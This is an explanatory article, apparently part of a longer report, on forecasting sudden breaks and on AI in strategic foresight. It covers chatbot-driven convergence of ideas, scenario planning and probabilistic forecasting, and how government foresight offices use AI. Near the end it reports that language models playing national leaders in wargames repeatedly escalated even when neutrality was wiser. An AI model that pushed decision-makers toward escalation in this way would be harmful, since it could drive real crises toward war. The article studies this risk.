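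Researchers can measure the effect of an action by replaying a game such as Freeciv with and without it. Suppose a civilisation's treasury collapses in 3% of 1,000 replays, and in 6% of another 1,000 in which it first declares war. Declaring war then raised the risk by three percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Researchers can score a causal forecast against that measured effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's Freeciv tests include both causal and conditional questions.

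Replays also make small probabilities much easier to check. If a collapse has a 3% chance, 1,000 replays will contain about 30 collapses, with a standard deviation of about five, while a 1% chance would give about ten. Replaying one saved game 1,000 times is enough to tell those two forecasts apart, which took more than 1,000 separate questions in the real world. Researchers used such replays to find that language models overestimate the chance of rare disasters in a simulated city.

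A game's designers wrote its rules, so every collapse in it is a possibility that someone had already imagined. Researchers can replay the game to measure the probability and causes of a break that the rules allow, but they can't use it to discover a kind of break that nobody thought to include, or to predict when a break will happen in the real world.

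## Do AI tools widen or narrow the futures people imagine?

Nobody can estimate the chance of a break that nobody has thought of, and planners have begun asking chatbots to help name possibilities. A chatbot can lengthen each person's list while shortening the group's combined list, so whether it widens their view depends on whether you measure individuals or the group.

Suppose ten planners each list possible shocks to a country's food supply. Working alone, each thinks of three, and the ten lists together contain 22 different shocks. With a chatbot, each planner lists six, of which five come from the same eight chatbot suggestions and one is the planner's own. Each planner now considers twice as many shocks, but the group considers at most 18 (the chatbot's eight plus the planners' ten), down from 22.

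The loss can be greater for an unlikely shock. Suppose each of ten planners has a 10% chance of thinking of it alone. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they all rely instead on a chatbot that gives everyone the same list, and there is a 20% chance that the shock is on it, each planner's chance doubles but the group's falls to 20%. If the chatbot gave each planner an independent list with the same 20% chance, the group's chance would rise to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The effect on the group therefore depends on how much the chatbot's answers vary between users.

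### How researchers measure range

The most direct method is to sort the answers by their main idea and count the groups. A raw count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as an idea that dominates, so researchers also calculate an effective number of ideas. If pᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten equally common ideas have an effective number of 10. If one idea makes up 91% of the answers and the other nine make up 1% each, the effective number is about 1.6.

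Sorting thousands of answers takes many judgements, so most studies measure semantic similarity instead. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a set of ideas in three ways: the average similarity over all pairs, the average similarity between each idea and the centre of the rest, and the average length of the links in the shortest network that connects all the ideas. The network can reveal clusters that the average over pairs hides. If half the ideas are near-copies of one proposal and half are near-copies of another, the average pair looks fairly different, but nearly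 every link in the network is short. Scores also depend on the embedding software, so ideas with a similarity of 0.7 in one study may be less alike than ideas with a similarity of 0.4 in another.

Terwiesch and colleagues also measure coverage, the distance from each human idea to the nearest AI idea. This may be the most useful measure for planning, because it can identify human ideas the AI missed.

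Expert ratings measure the range of a set of ideas only if experts judge the set as a whole. Researchers usually ask them to rate one idea at a time for quality or novelty, and a set of excellent but nearly identical ideas would score well on both.

### Stories, toys and products

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers, and the least creative writers gained the most.

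Access to one AI idea also raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 10.7% of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories, and access to five raised it by 8.9%. Writers with AI rated their own stories no differently than unaided writers did. None of them could have noticed the loss of variety, which appears only when someone compares all the stories.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School found a larger effect in brainstorming, using data from five earlier experiments. In one task, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without AI were unique. Across the experiments, 37 of 45 comparisons showed a significant loss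 of diversity. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts.

Terwiesch and colleagues then compared human and AI ideas in five datasets. The table shows the average similarity between pairs of ideas, and lower values mean the ideas are more diverse.

| Task | Human ideas | AI-aided ideas |
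|---|---|---|
| New products for students, under $50 | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 |
| Unmet needs in reuse and recycling | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
| Solutions to such needs | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Consequences of an imagined event | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| New uses for an object | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The fourth task is the closest to thinking about breaks, because people have to work out what would follow from something that has not happened. Its human pool came from 151 American adults and its AI pool from GPT-4. The gap between the human and AI pools was small in the last task, which used the older GPT-3. To check that the gap in product ideas was not just a matter of style, the researchers had AI rewrite all the ideas, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

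A wide range of unusual ideas includes many unattractive ones. Potential customers rated the AI's product ideas higher on average than the human ones, and an AI idea was seven times as likely to reach the top tenth. The more a human idea differed from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Humans and AI produced equal numbers of ideas that were both novel and attractive, but humans produced most of those that were novel and unattractive. A company loses little by dropping unattractive products, but someone listing possible breaks has more to lose by dropping unlikely ones, since a few of the possibilities that most judges would dismiss later matter.

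### Different models, similar answers

If chatbots from different companies gave different answers, a group could keep its range of ideas by using several. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. The requests were ones people had made to chatbots. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Qwen family gave the same sentence word for word.

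In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues report that the answers formed two visible groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used. They compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs of the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains,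 but much less than the first comparison implied.

They also found no sign of two distinct groups. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river metaphor, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. An answer could contain several metaphors. Among answers with only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which is still very concentrated, as Schaeffer and colleagues accept.

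Neither team knows whether people would do any better, and they might not, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers to find out, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Scenarios written with AI

Evidence about stories and toys applies only indirectly to planning. Planners usually write a small set of scenarios, or possible futures, to prepare for different outcomes. Spaniol and Rowland, in *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023), noted that ChatGPT could produce any number of scenarios at almost no cost, and thought them useful as raw material for people to develop. In *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight* (2023), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, called the range of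 ChatGPT's scenarios "quite narrow and limited" because the model draws on how the world worked in the past.

Most later studies did not measure the range of futures people imagined. Wu (2025) came closest in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*. He ran four-hour scenario workshops with 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms. One firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, and the other two used an assistant built on Google's Gemini.

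| Output of the workshop | Without AI (one firm) | With AI (average of two firms) |
|---|---|---|
| External forces that could shape the future | 14 | 25.5 |
| Strategic options | 7 | 12.5 |
| Finished scenarios | 3 | 3 |

The AI groups considered many more forces but ended with the same number of scenarios, perhaps because of the time limit. Because there were only two AI groups and one group without AI, the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the firms. Neither increase was significant at the 5% level. Wu also did not report how much the two AI groups' lists overlapped. If both firms received much the same 25 forces, each firm considered a wider range of forces, but the range across firms may have shrunk.

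*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a day-long session on the future of recycling with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. The managers were given a table of seven themes, such as product design and energy supply, with two or three possible directions for each, making 288 possible combinations. Two groups each chose one combination, and a facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote a scenario for each. The researchers had prepared two more scenarios in the same way.

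Most sentences in the four scenarios restate one of the chosen directions, and the scenarios are similar in style. All four take place in 2045, although none of the published prompts mentions a year (the facilitators may have set it in later prompts). A break that nobody had put in the table was unlikely to appear. Persson and colleagues raise this worry, and give Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of a shock that would matter for recycling but that a model trained on the past might not bring up. But the exercise did provoke discussion, for instance when ChatGPT described as positive some trends that managers had thought negative. Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards, and on average they rated the value ChatGPT added at 4.3 out of 5. There was no comparison group without AI.

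Other studies count scenarios or check their quality:

- QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a university's summary of a government pilot, reports eight scenarios instead of the usual four at about 60% lower cost. It doesn't report how different the eight were.
- *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) found 30 of 34 AI scenarios valid. Its scores rewarded answers that kept to the supplied background and the prompt, so a scenario that departed sharply from the background would have lost marks.
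- *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared AI and human scenarios about ecology in Europe. Experts couldn't tell them apart, and rated GPT-3.5's scenarios as more human-like than the ones people wrote, although its vocabulary was narrow and many of its texts were incomplete.
- *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* added AI participants to a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. The AI contributed new perspectives but could not replace individual experts.

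The result for GPT-3.5 suggests caution in relying on experts to judge whether a set of scenarios is broad enough, because an expert who reads one plausible scenario at a time has no reason to notice that the set is narrow.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Forecasters who ask the same model for help may also move towards the same number. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in November 2023 with 991 people and six questions about quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that did not give forecasts.

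Both GPT-4 Turbo groups were more accurate than the control group, by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the deliberately bad one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. Without it, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. Since the control group also had a chatbot, the trial doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

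Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to make forecasts more alike and so make the group's median forecast less accurate. They tested the median's accuracy but not the spread of the forecasts. Over all six questions, the median's error was 0.52 for the group with the good assistant, 0.41 for the group with the bad one and 0.55 for the control group. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.11, 0.28 and 0.15, so the group with the bad assistant went from the smallest error to the largest. The researchers concluded that AI help did not consistently make the group's median forecast less accurate.

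A group's median forecast can be accurate even when its forecasts have become less varied, so the result is little evidence about breaks. When forecasters' errors are correlated, their average is only as accurate as that of a smaller group of independent forecasters. For example, 100 forecasters with a typical error of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent forecasters, and their average is typically off by 3.3. Suppose an assistant cuts each person's error by 24%, to 7.6, but raises the correlation to 0.5. The 100 are then equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and their average is typically off by 5.4, even though each person has become more accurate. With these numbers, the assistant makes the group's average less accurate once the correlation passes about 0.18.

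The error that forecasters share could be very large at a break. If the assistant extends a trend that then turns, everyone who followed it misses in the same direction. The trial's questions covered ordinary movements over about five weeks, so this kind of failure was unlikely to appear.

### Why the answers converge

Part of the cause is that developers train language models to predict which words are likely to come next, so a model's most likely answers are the ideas people write about most often. The settings that control word choice can strengthen this tendency. Suppose a model gives three possible futures probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A setting called temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes, but at T = 0.5 the three become 78%, 20% and 2%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely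 options that together reach a given share. At 90%, the share Jiang and colleagues used, the third future would never appear. Real models apply these settings word by word, so the effect on whole ideas is less tidy. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas as 1 minus their average similarity. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity only from 0.618 to 0.679, and higher settings often produced nonsense.

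Preference training may narrow the answers further. Developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, to steer the language model towards answers that score highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched the human ratings much less closely among answers that people thought about equally good. If a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, training pushes the language model towards that one. But similar outputs may originate before preference training, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for their origin in base models, which have not had that training.

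Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models are similar because they share training data or were trained on text generated by other models. The researchers could not establish the cause because the companies keep the details of their training private. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop in which narrow training data lead to narrow output, which shapes what users expect and write, and their writing can then become training data.

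Users add to the convergence by staying near the first suggestion they see. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers with access to AI ideas were about 5% closer to those ideas than stories by unaided writers. This habit may persist after people stop using AI. In the experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who received a list of thinking strategies from a language model individually produced a narrower set of ideas than people without one, and the groups still differed when everyone later worked without AI. A list of ready-made ideas did not have this narrowing effect at first.

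### Which remedies work

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several remedies on the student product task. Each score is 1 minus the average similarity among 100 ideas (200 for the humans), so a higher score means more varied ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that humans picked | 0.739 |
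| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft, then diversify | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| AI ideas that the model twice made "bolder" | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The last row matters most for a group. Asking for 100 ideas in one conversation gave a far wider set than asking for one idea in each of 100 separate conversations, probably because the model can avoid repeating ideas already in the conversation. A hundred employees who each ask for one idea are using separate conversations, so the group would be better served if one person asked for a long list and shared it.

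Planners can extend this approach by asking the model for a distribution of answers, meaning several possibilities with a probability for each. Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors also support asking for lists. Of the 37 images that appeared, 26 occurred only in answers that offered several metaphors, though most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. Neither experiment asked for probabilities. Probabilities could help a planner look past the first item, but they would need checking, since language models have overestimated the chance of rare disasters in simulated cities.

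Giving models a persona had mixed results. Personas such as a nursing student who works night shifts brought GPT-4o close to the human score, while stranger ones, such as Martians, moved the ideas away from human ones into new clusters. But in the reuse and recycling data that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, ideas that GPT-4 produced with a random persona were more alike than those without one in all four comparisons (0.56 against 0.465 in one of them). The metaphor tests suggest that some of the gain may be in the wording rather than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of spread in the embeddings more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

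Pooling several models statistically matched the human score. Three of the four models in the pool scored between 0.752 and 0.756 alone, and the pool was only slightly better than the best of them, so pooling mainly protected against choosing a poor model. All the models date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer models were not always more diverse. For example, o3-mini scored 0.495 and kept proposing desk organisers. Jiang and colleagues' warning about overlap between models also applies here, because a pool can't supply a possibility that every model in it leaves out.

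Letting people write first has the clearest logic. If the ten planners in the opening example each write down their own three shocks before they open the chatbot, the group keeps its 22 shocks and can gain up to eight more. Meincke recommends starting with human ideas for this reason, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The nearest test is in the row where the model received students' ideas and had to find another solution to the same problem. Starting from human ideas widened the model's answers, but no student went on to work with the model, so the experiment can't show whether people keep their own ideas after seeing the AI's.

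### The case that AI widens the range

Most of these studies compare one model with dozens of people. That is the right test when thousands of people consult the same chatbot, but a planning team may be a handful of colleagues with the same training, and their ideas could vary much less than those of 200 students. Even a chatbot's most common suggestions may be new to such a team. QUT cites reliance on in-house expertise as a reason to use AI in foresight work.

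People may also react against AI ideas instead of copying them. In an experiment with more than 800 people in over 40 countries, participants saw example ideas, some from ChatGPT, before writing their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the pool of human ideas became more diverse, although individual ideas were no more creative. These participants wrote alone after seeing the examples, whereas the brainstormers who named nine identical toys worked directly with the chatbot.

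Generating more ideas also helps. Workshops usually consider few factors and end with three to five narratives, and *Polyscene* (2026) proposes automated methods to cover more of the possible futures. In a study of product ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues found that increasing the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000 cut the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea by 12%, with no sign of levelling off. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell by only 7%. The second figure is more relevant to sudden breaks. A person would also still have to read a thousand suggestions and decide which deserved attention.

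A longer list of risks would also not have prevented some of the best-known forecasting failures. British officials, for example, had already listed new infectious diseases as a risk in 2015 but allowed for only about 100 deaths.

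## Which futures do institutions take seriously, and does AI change that?

Listing a possible future, as British officials did with new infectious diseases, is the weakest sign that an institution takes it seriously. Outsiders can also check whether the institution has estimated its probability, put an official in charge of it, budgeted for it, or rehearsed it.

An institution may rehearse a future, estimate its probability or prepare for it without doing the other two. Johns Hopkins rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic in October 2019 without saying how likely it was. RAND's AI system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's government would collapse, but an estimate doesn't oblige anyone to prepare. The Pentagon plans and buys equipment for a war over Taiwan. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* warns that the dominance of this scenario skews investment and doctrine towards one set of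 assumptions and may lead planners to overlook other threats.

No institution can prepare for everything. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) cites an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, yet COVID-19 caught it unprepared. Planners have to choose which futures to prepare for, and they disagree about whether probabilities help.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

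Scenario planning grew out of work on nuclear war at RAND after the Second World War. Statistical methods had helped the Allies choose tactics, but nobody had data on a nuclear exchange. RAND's first model of nuclear strategy produced a plan to send ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them. The model gave no weight to the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, instead wrote imagined histories to give officials "ersatz experience" of a war that had never happened.

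Businesses later adopted the method. In its best-known form, planners pick two uncertainties and describe the four worlds that result from combining the extremes of each. They then assume one of these worlds has come about and work backwards to its causes, a step called backcasting. The aim is to change how people think about the future, not to predict it.

Many scenario planners leave out probabilities on purpose. An unprecedented event has no past frequency, so a probability for it may be a guess that looks like a measurement. People may also stop discussing an event once it is given a low probability. Suppose an agency lists 20 independent breaks, each with a 2% chance of happening in the next decade, and drops everything below 5%. It will drop all 20, although the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

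Forecasters can answer that the agency's mistake was the cut-off. If it had multiplied each probability by the expected harm, a 2% chance of a million deaths would have ranked far above a 50% chance of a thousand. Without probabilities, people tend to take the most vivid story most seriously. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people may think a war with China triggered by a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, which is impossible. A story with five steps, each 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 17% chance of coming true, but the extra detail makes it more convincing.

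Unlikely futures can also drop out of the discussion when scenarios have no probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote scenarios for advanced AI without probabilities. Its team began with 25 factors and kept nine. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, so there are 512 combinations. The team then used its judgement to discard combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

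One factor the team dropped was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence in under a month. The team reasoned that such a jump would matter mainly by making misaligned AI more likely. It also dropped two other sudden breaks, a global recession and a Chinese move on Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. It left out a future in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, although it did not consider that future unlikely. These choices narrowed the set of futures as firmly as a probability cut-off would have, but they produced no numbers that anyone could check later.

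In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic calls it hubris to think that a careful enough model can reveal the future, but he also criticises some scenario planners for talking as if nothing about the future could be known. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about when to estimate probabilities. If planners finish their list of possible futures first, a low estimate can't stop anyone from suggesting an idea, and the agency can still use the estimates to divide its budget.

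### One scenario, two procedures

In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, and Scoblic and Tetlock use them as their main example. In them, China is "triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" or "imploding". The "imploding" scenario, in which domestic instability undermines the country's influence abroad, is the closest to a sudden break.

American scenario planners would assume that China had imploded and work backwards. They might decide that a banking crisis came first, followed by a split in the leadership. They would then ask what the United States would wish it had prepared, such as contacts with provincial officials or a plan in case control of China's nuclear weapons became uncertain. They can do this without estimating how likely a collapse is, and some of the preparations would be useful in other crises too. But policymakers can't tell from the exercise whether to pay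 for these preparations before preparing for a triumphant China. Scoblic and Tetlock complain that scenarios covering rise, fall and everything in between give no basis for choosing.

They propose breaking each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which future is emerging. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will China report that its economy shrank in any year before 2030?" passes the test, but "Will China threaten American interests?" does not.

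Suppose the planners give the implosion a 3% chance. They also think that a reported contraction before 2030 has a 30% chance if China is heading for implosion and a 3% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a contraction is then

0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 3.8%.

If it happens, the chance of implosion rises to 0.009/0.0381, or 24%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 2.2%.

The forecast is useful even before the answer is known. If forecasters raise the chance of a contraction from 3.8% to 20%, the chance of implosion becomes 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 2.2%, or about 6.5%, provided the news behind the change affects the scenario only through this question. The risk has doubled although no contraction has happened yet. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this the main advantage over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies have kept since the 1960s, because an analyst with such a list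 has to wait for a sign to appear.

The weak point is the 30% and the 3%, which come from the planners' judgement because few great powers have ever imploded. Another difficulty is choosing questions whose answers would change the odds. For a "triumphant" China, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but both were unlikely even for a China on its way to dominance, so the answers hardly changed the odds.

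Choosing good questions is also hard because people are poor at recognising which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a statistical study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that American diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of events as they happened. A varied set of questions reduces the risk of missing important events. But some breaks, such as Assad's fall, depend on hidden attitudes that are hard to turn into a question.

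RAND and Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. Project staff agree on a topic with the officials concerned, write scenarios, and break each one into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those whose answers would be most useful. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, and reconsider their assumptions when an answer surprises them. The AI system that produced the 20% figure for Iran has the same name.

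### What foresight offices do with AI

Many governments and companies have foresight units, whose staff look for early signs of change and write scenarios. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, whom they recruited through their own networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's. Two-thirds already used AI in this work, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025).

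Of those users, 69% used AI to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* presents 60% to 69% as shares of all participants, but the survey's chart covers only those who already used AI. Among all 167 respondents, the shares were therefore about 40% to 46%.

The survey distinguishes three levels of use:

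- Most users had AI gather and summarise material, which sped up the work by about 10% to 15%.
- Others used it to suggest ideas and to test ideas that people had written.
- Very few had built it into the whole process with their own tools.

Some respondents used AI to imagine extreme scenarios or look for blind spots. But when users named AI's main benefit, 39% mentioned saving time, 12% new ideas and 7% better quality or wider scope. Respondents also reported that AI struggled to identify low-probability signals and possible disruptions. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and the survey did not compare the futures that offices considered with and without AI.

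Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also kept some public officials from entering internal documents into AI tools.

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two OECD staff members used a chatbot to prepare scenarios for upcoming strategy meetings. Each had minutes to do work that would normally take weeks. They first wrote down their organisation's aims, the people it dealt with and the outside forces that could affect it, such as elections. Then, using seven prompts, they had the chatbot list possible disruptions, including the "most surprising and impactful" ones, combine them into four stories, and add two questions that each story raised for the organisation's strategy.

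They judged the results good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues but not for official publication without thorough review. A meeting that would have had no scenarios could now have four. But many offices using the same seven prompts could get much the same four scenarios, since separate conversations with the same model tend to produce similar ideas.

### Who consults AI forecasters

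In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, said that policy was a series of complicated bets and that he would like to know the odds. According to Lawfare, which quotes him, the American government still relied mainly on expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games when COVID-19 arrived.

Several public bodies now use statistical or machine-learning forecasts of conflict. VIEWS has users at the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service, according to *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, a model run by ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence. Researchers at the University of the German Armed Forces are building a system for Germany's defence ministry that will also analyse images of crowds and traffic.

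These users mostly ask how much violence to expect over the next few months. CAST correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. Criminal factions were already fighting there, so the forecast was not a warning of a new conflict.

Fewer public examples involve systems that answer open questions about politics, and RAND's is the clearest. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* says that people usually vet the inputs and outputs when a government agency commissions a forecast, but nobody did so for the Iran figure, which also used no classified information. Anthony Vassalo, who directs RAND's forecasting work, told Fortune (2026) that the results should show policymakers how sanctions, diplomacy or support for civil society would change the odds. Nobody has yet properly tested causal forecasts like these on real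 policies, so the 20% baseline deserves more trust than an estimate of how sanctions would change it.

RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro also want intelligence agencies to use forecasts more routinely. Their *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) proposes adding forecasts to existing methods such as scenario planning, to express uncertainty more clearly. SCSP, an American think tank, found in *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. SCSP saw more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and identify possible outcomes. Central banks appear in the public record mainly as the subject of such forecasts, as in the Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve.

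Public bodies could copy how Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of Metaculus and, for six events, the group's own panel of experts. It includes the AI systems' reasons and shows the expert forecasts with and without a correction for the panel's past pessimism. Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June and the Metaculus figures from 11 August, so some of the disagreement may come from news in between. Readers can still see where the forecasters differ, which a single combined probability would hide.

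### Relying on the same few models

The tools that foresight experts in the survey named most often were Microsoft's Copilot (22%) and ChatGPT (16%), which both ran mainly on OpenAI's models at the time. According to CADE's *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, the European Commission already treats dependence on a few non-European providers of services such as cloud computing as a strategic risk. The usual worry is that a supplier might cut off access, but a worse problem for foresight is that offices using the same model may mistake its repeated answer for independent confirmation.

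Suppose a minister thinks an attack has a 10% chance and asks three agencies whether to expect one. Each agency is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, and all three say no. If they reached their answers independently, each "no" divides the odds of an attack by four, and the chance drops to 0.17%. If all three passed on the same AI model's answer, the odds are divided by four only once, and the chance is 2.7%. A minister who mistakes the second case for the first will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 16.

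Asking each agency which model it used and having analysts record their own view before they see the model's output would both reduce this error, and neither step is expensive. Opaque systems make the error harder to spot, and the United Nations University says that governments already use systems that produce probabilities without explanations.

Institutions can create the same dependence without AI. The British government has published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it says are not predictions, and hopes departments will use them as a shared baseline, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A shared baseline makes departments' plans consistent, but a future missing from the five scenarios is then likely to be missing from every plan.

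### Questions chosen because they can be scored

Forecasters improve by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, so they favour questions that will soon have clear answers. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to distinguish from random guesses three to five years ahead, which is another reason to keep questions short-term. But many breaks that matter to a government are further away or hard to define.

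An office can easily ask whether Vladimir Putin will leave power within two years. It is much harder to ask what his departure would mean for relations between Russia and the United States, which officials need to know to prepare. If the office rewards its forecasters for accuracy, they will put more effort into the first question. AI strengthens this tendency because software can write and score thousands of questions about published statistics but few about the character of a future government.

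Offices could reserve some of their effort for futures they can't yet turn into scorable questions, and judge that work by whether it produced a plan. The filter in RAND's procedure also helps, because it selects questions based on what their answers would add.

### When a simulated crisis becomes evidence

Kahn wanted officials to use his imagined wars as substitutes for case histories. Generative AI can now produce such scenarios in large numbers, with maps, timelines and a percentage probability. A recent name for this output is "synthetic foresight", and some fear that officials in a nuclear crisis will treat it as a prediction.

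How often an outcome appears in generated stories doesn't measure how likely it is. Historians and novelists write far more about crises that became wars than about crises that faded. Suppose 1% of real crises escalate, but writers produce 20 times as much text about each one that does as about each one that doesn't. In stories from a model that simply reflected that text, about 17% of crises would escalate. Language models playing national leaders in wargames repeatedly escalated, even when staying neutral would have made more sense.

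The error could also reinforce itself. One government sees the 17%, raises its alert level and moves missiles. Its rival's system counts these movements as signs of an attack, so the rival moves its own missiles, which the first government's system counts as confirmation. Neither side has learned anything about the other's original intentions. A Lawfare article on AI as an oracle makes the related point that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments react to each other's moves, which limits how accurate any political forecast can be.

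So far, the evidence on this danger in nuclear crises comes from wargames and invented cases, and some of it points the other way. In a simulated Taiwan crisis hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasons for the AI's recommendations. Delay can be dangerous, but in a nuclear crisis it also gives people time to question a false alarm.

Forecasts can also affect events outside nuclear crises. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme warns that a prediction of unrest may tempt a government to crack down in advance. The International Organisation for Migration published its forecast of displacement in Somalia with less geographical detail than it had available, and *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* links this to the risk of drawing attention to vulnerable people.

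### Examining more unlikely branches

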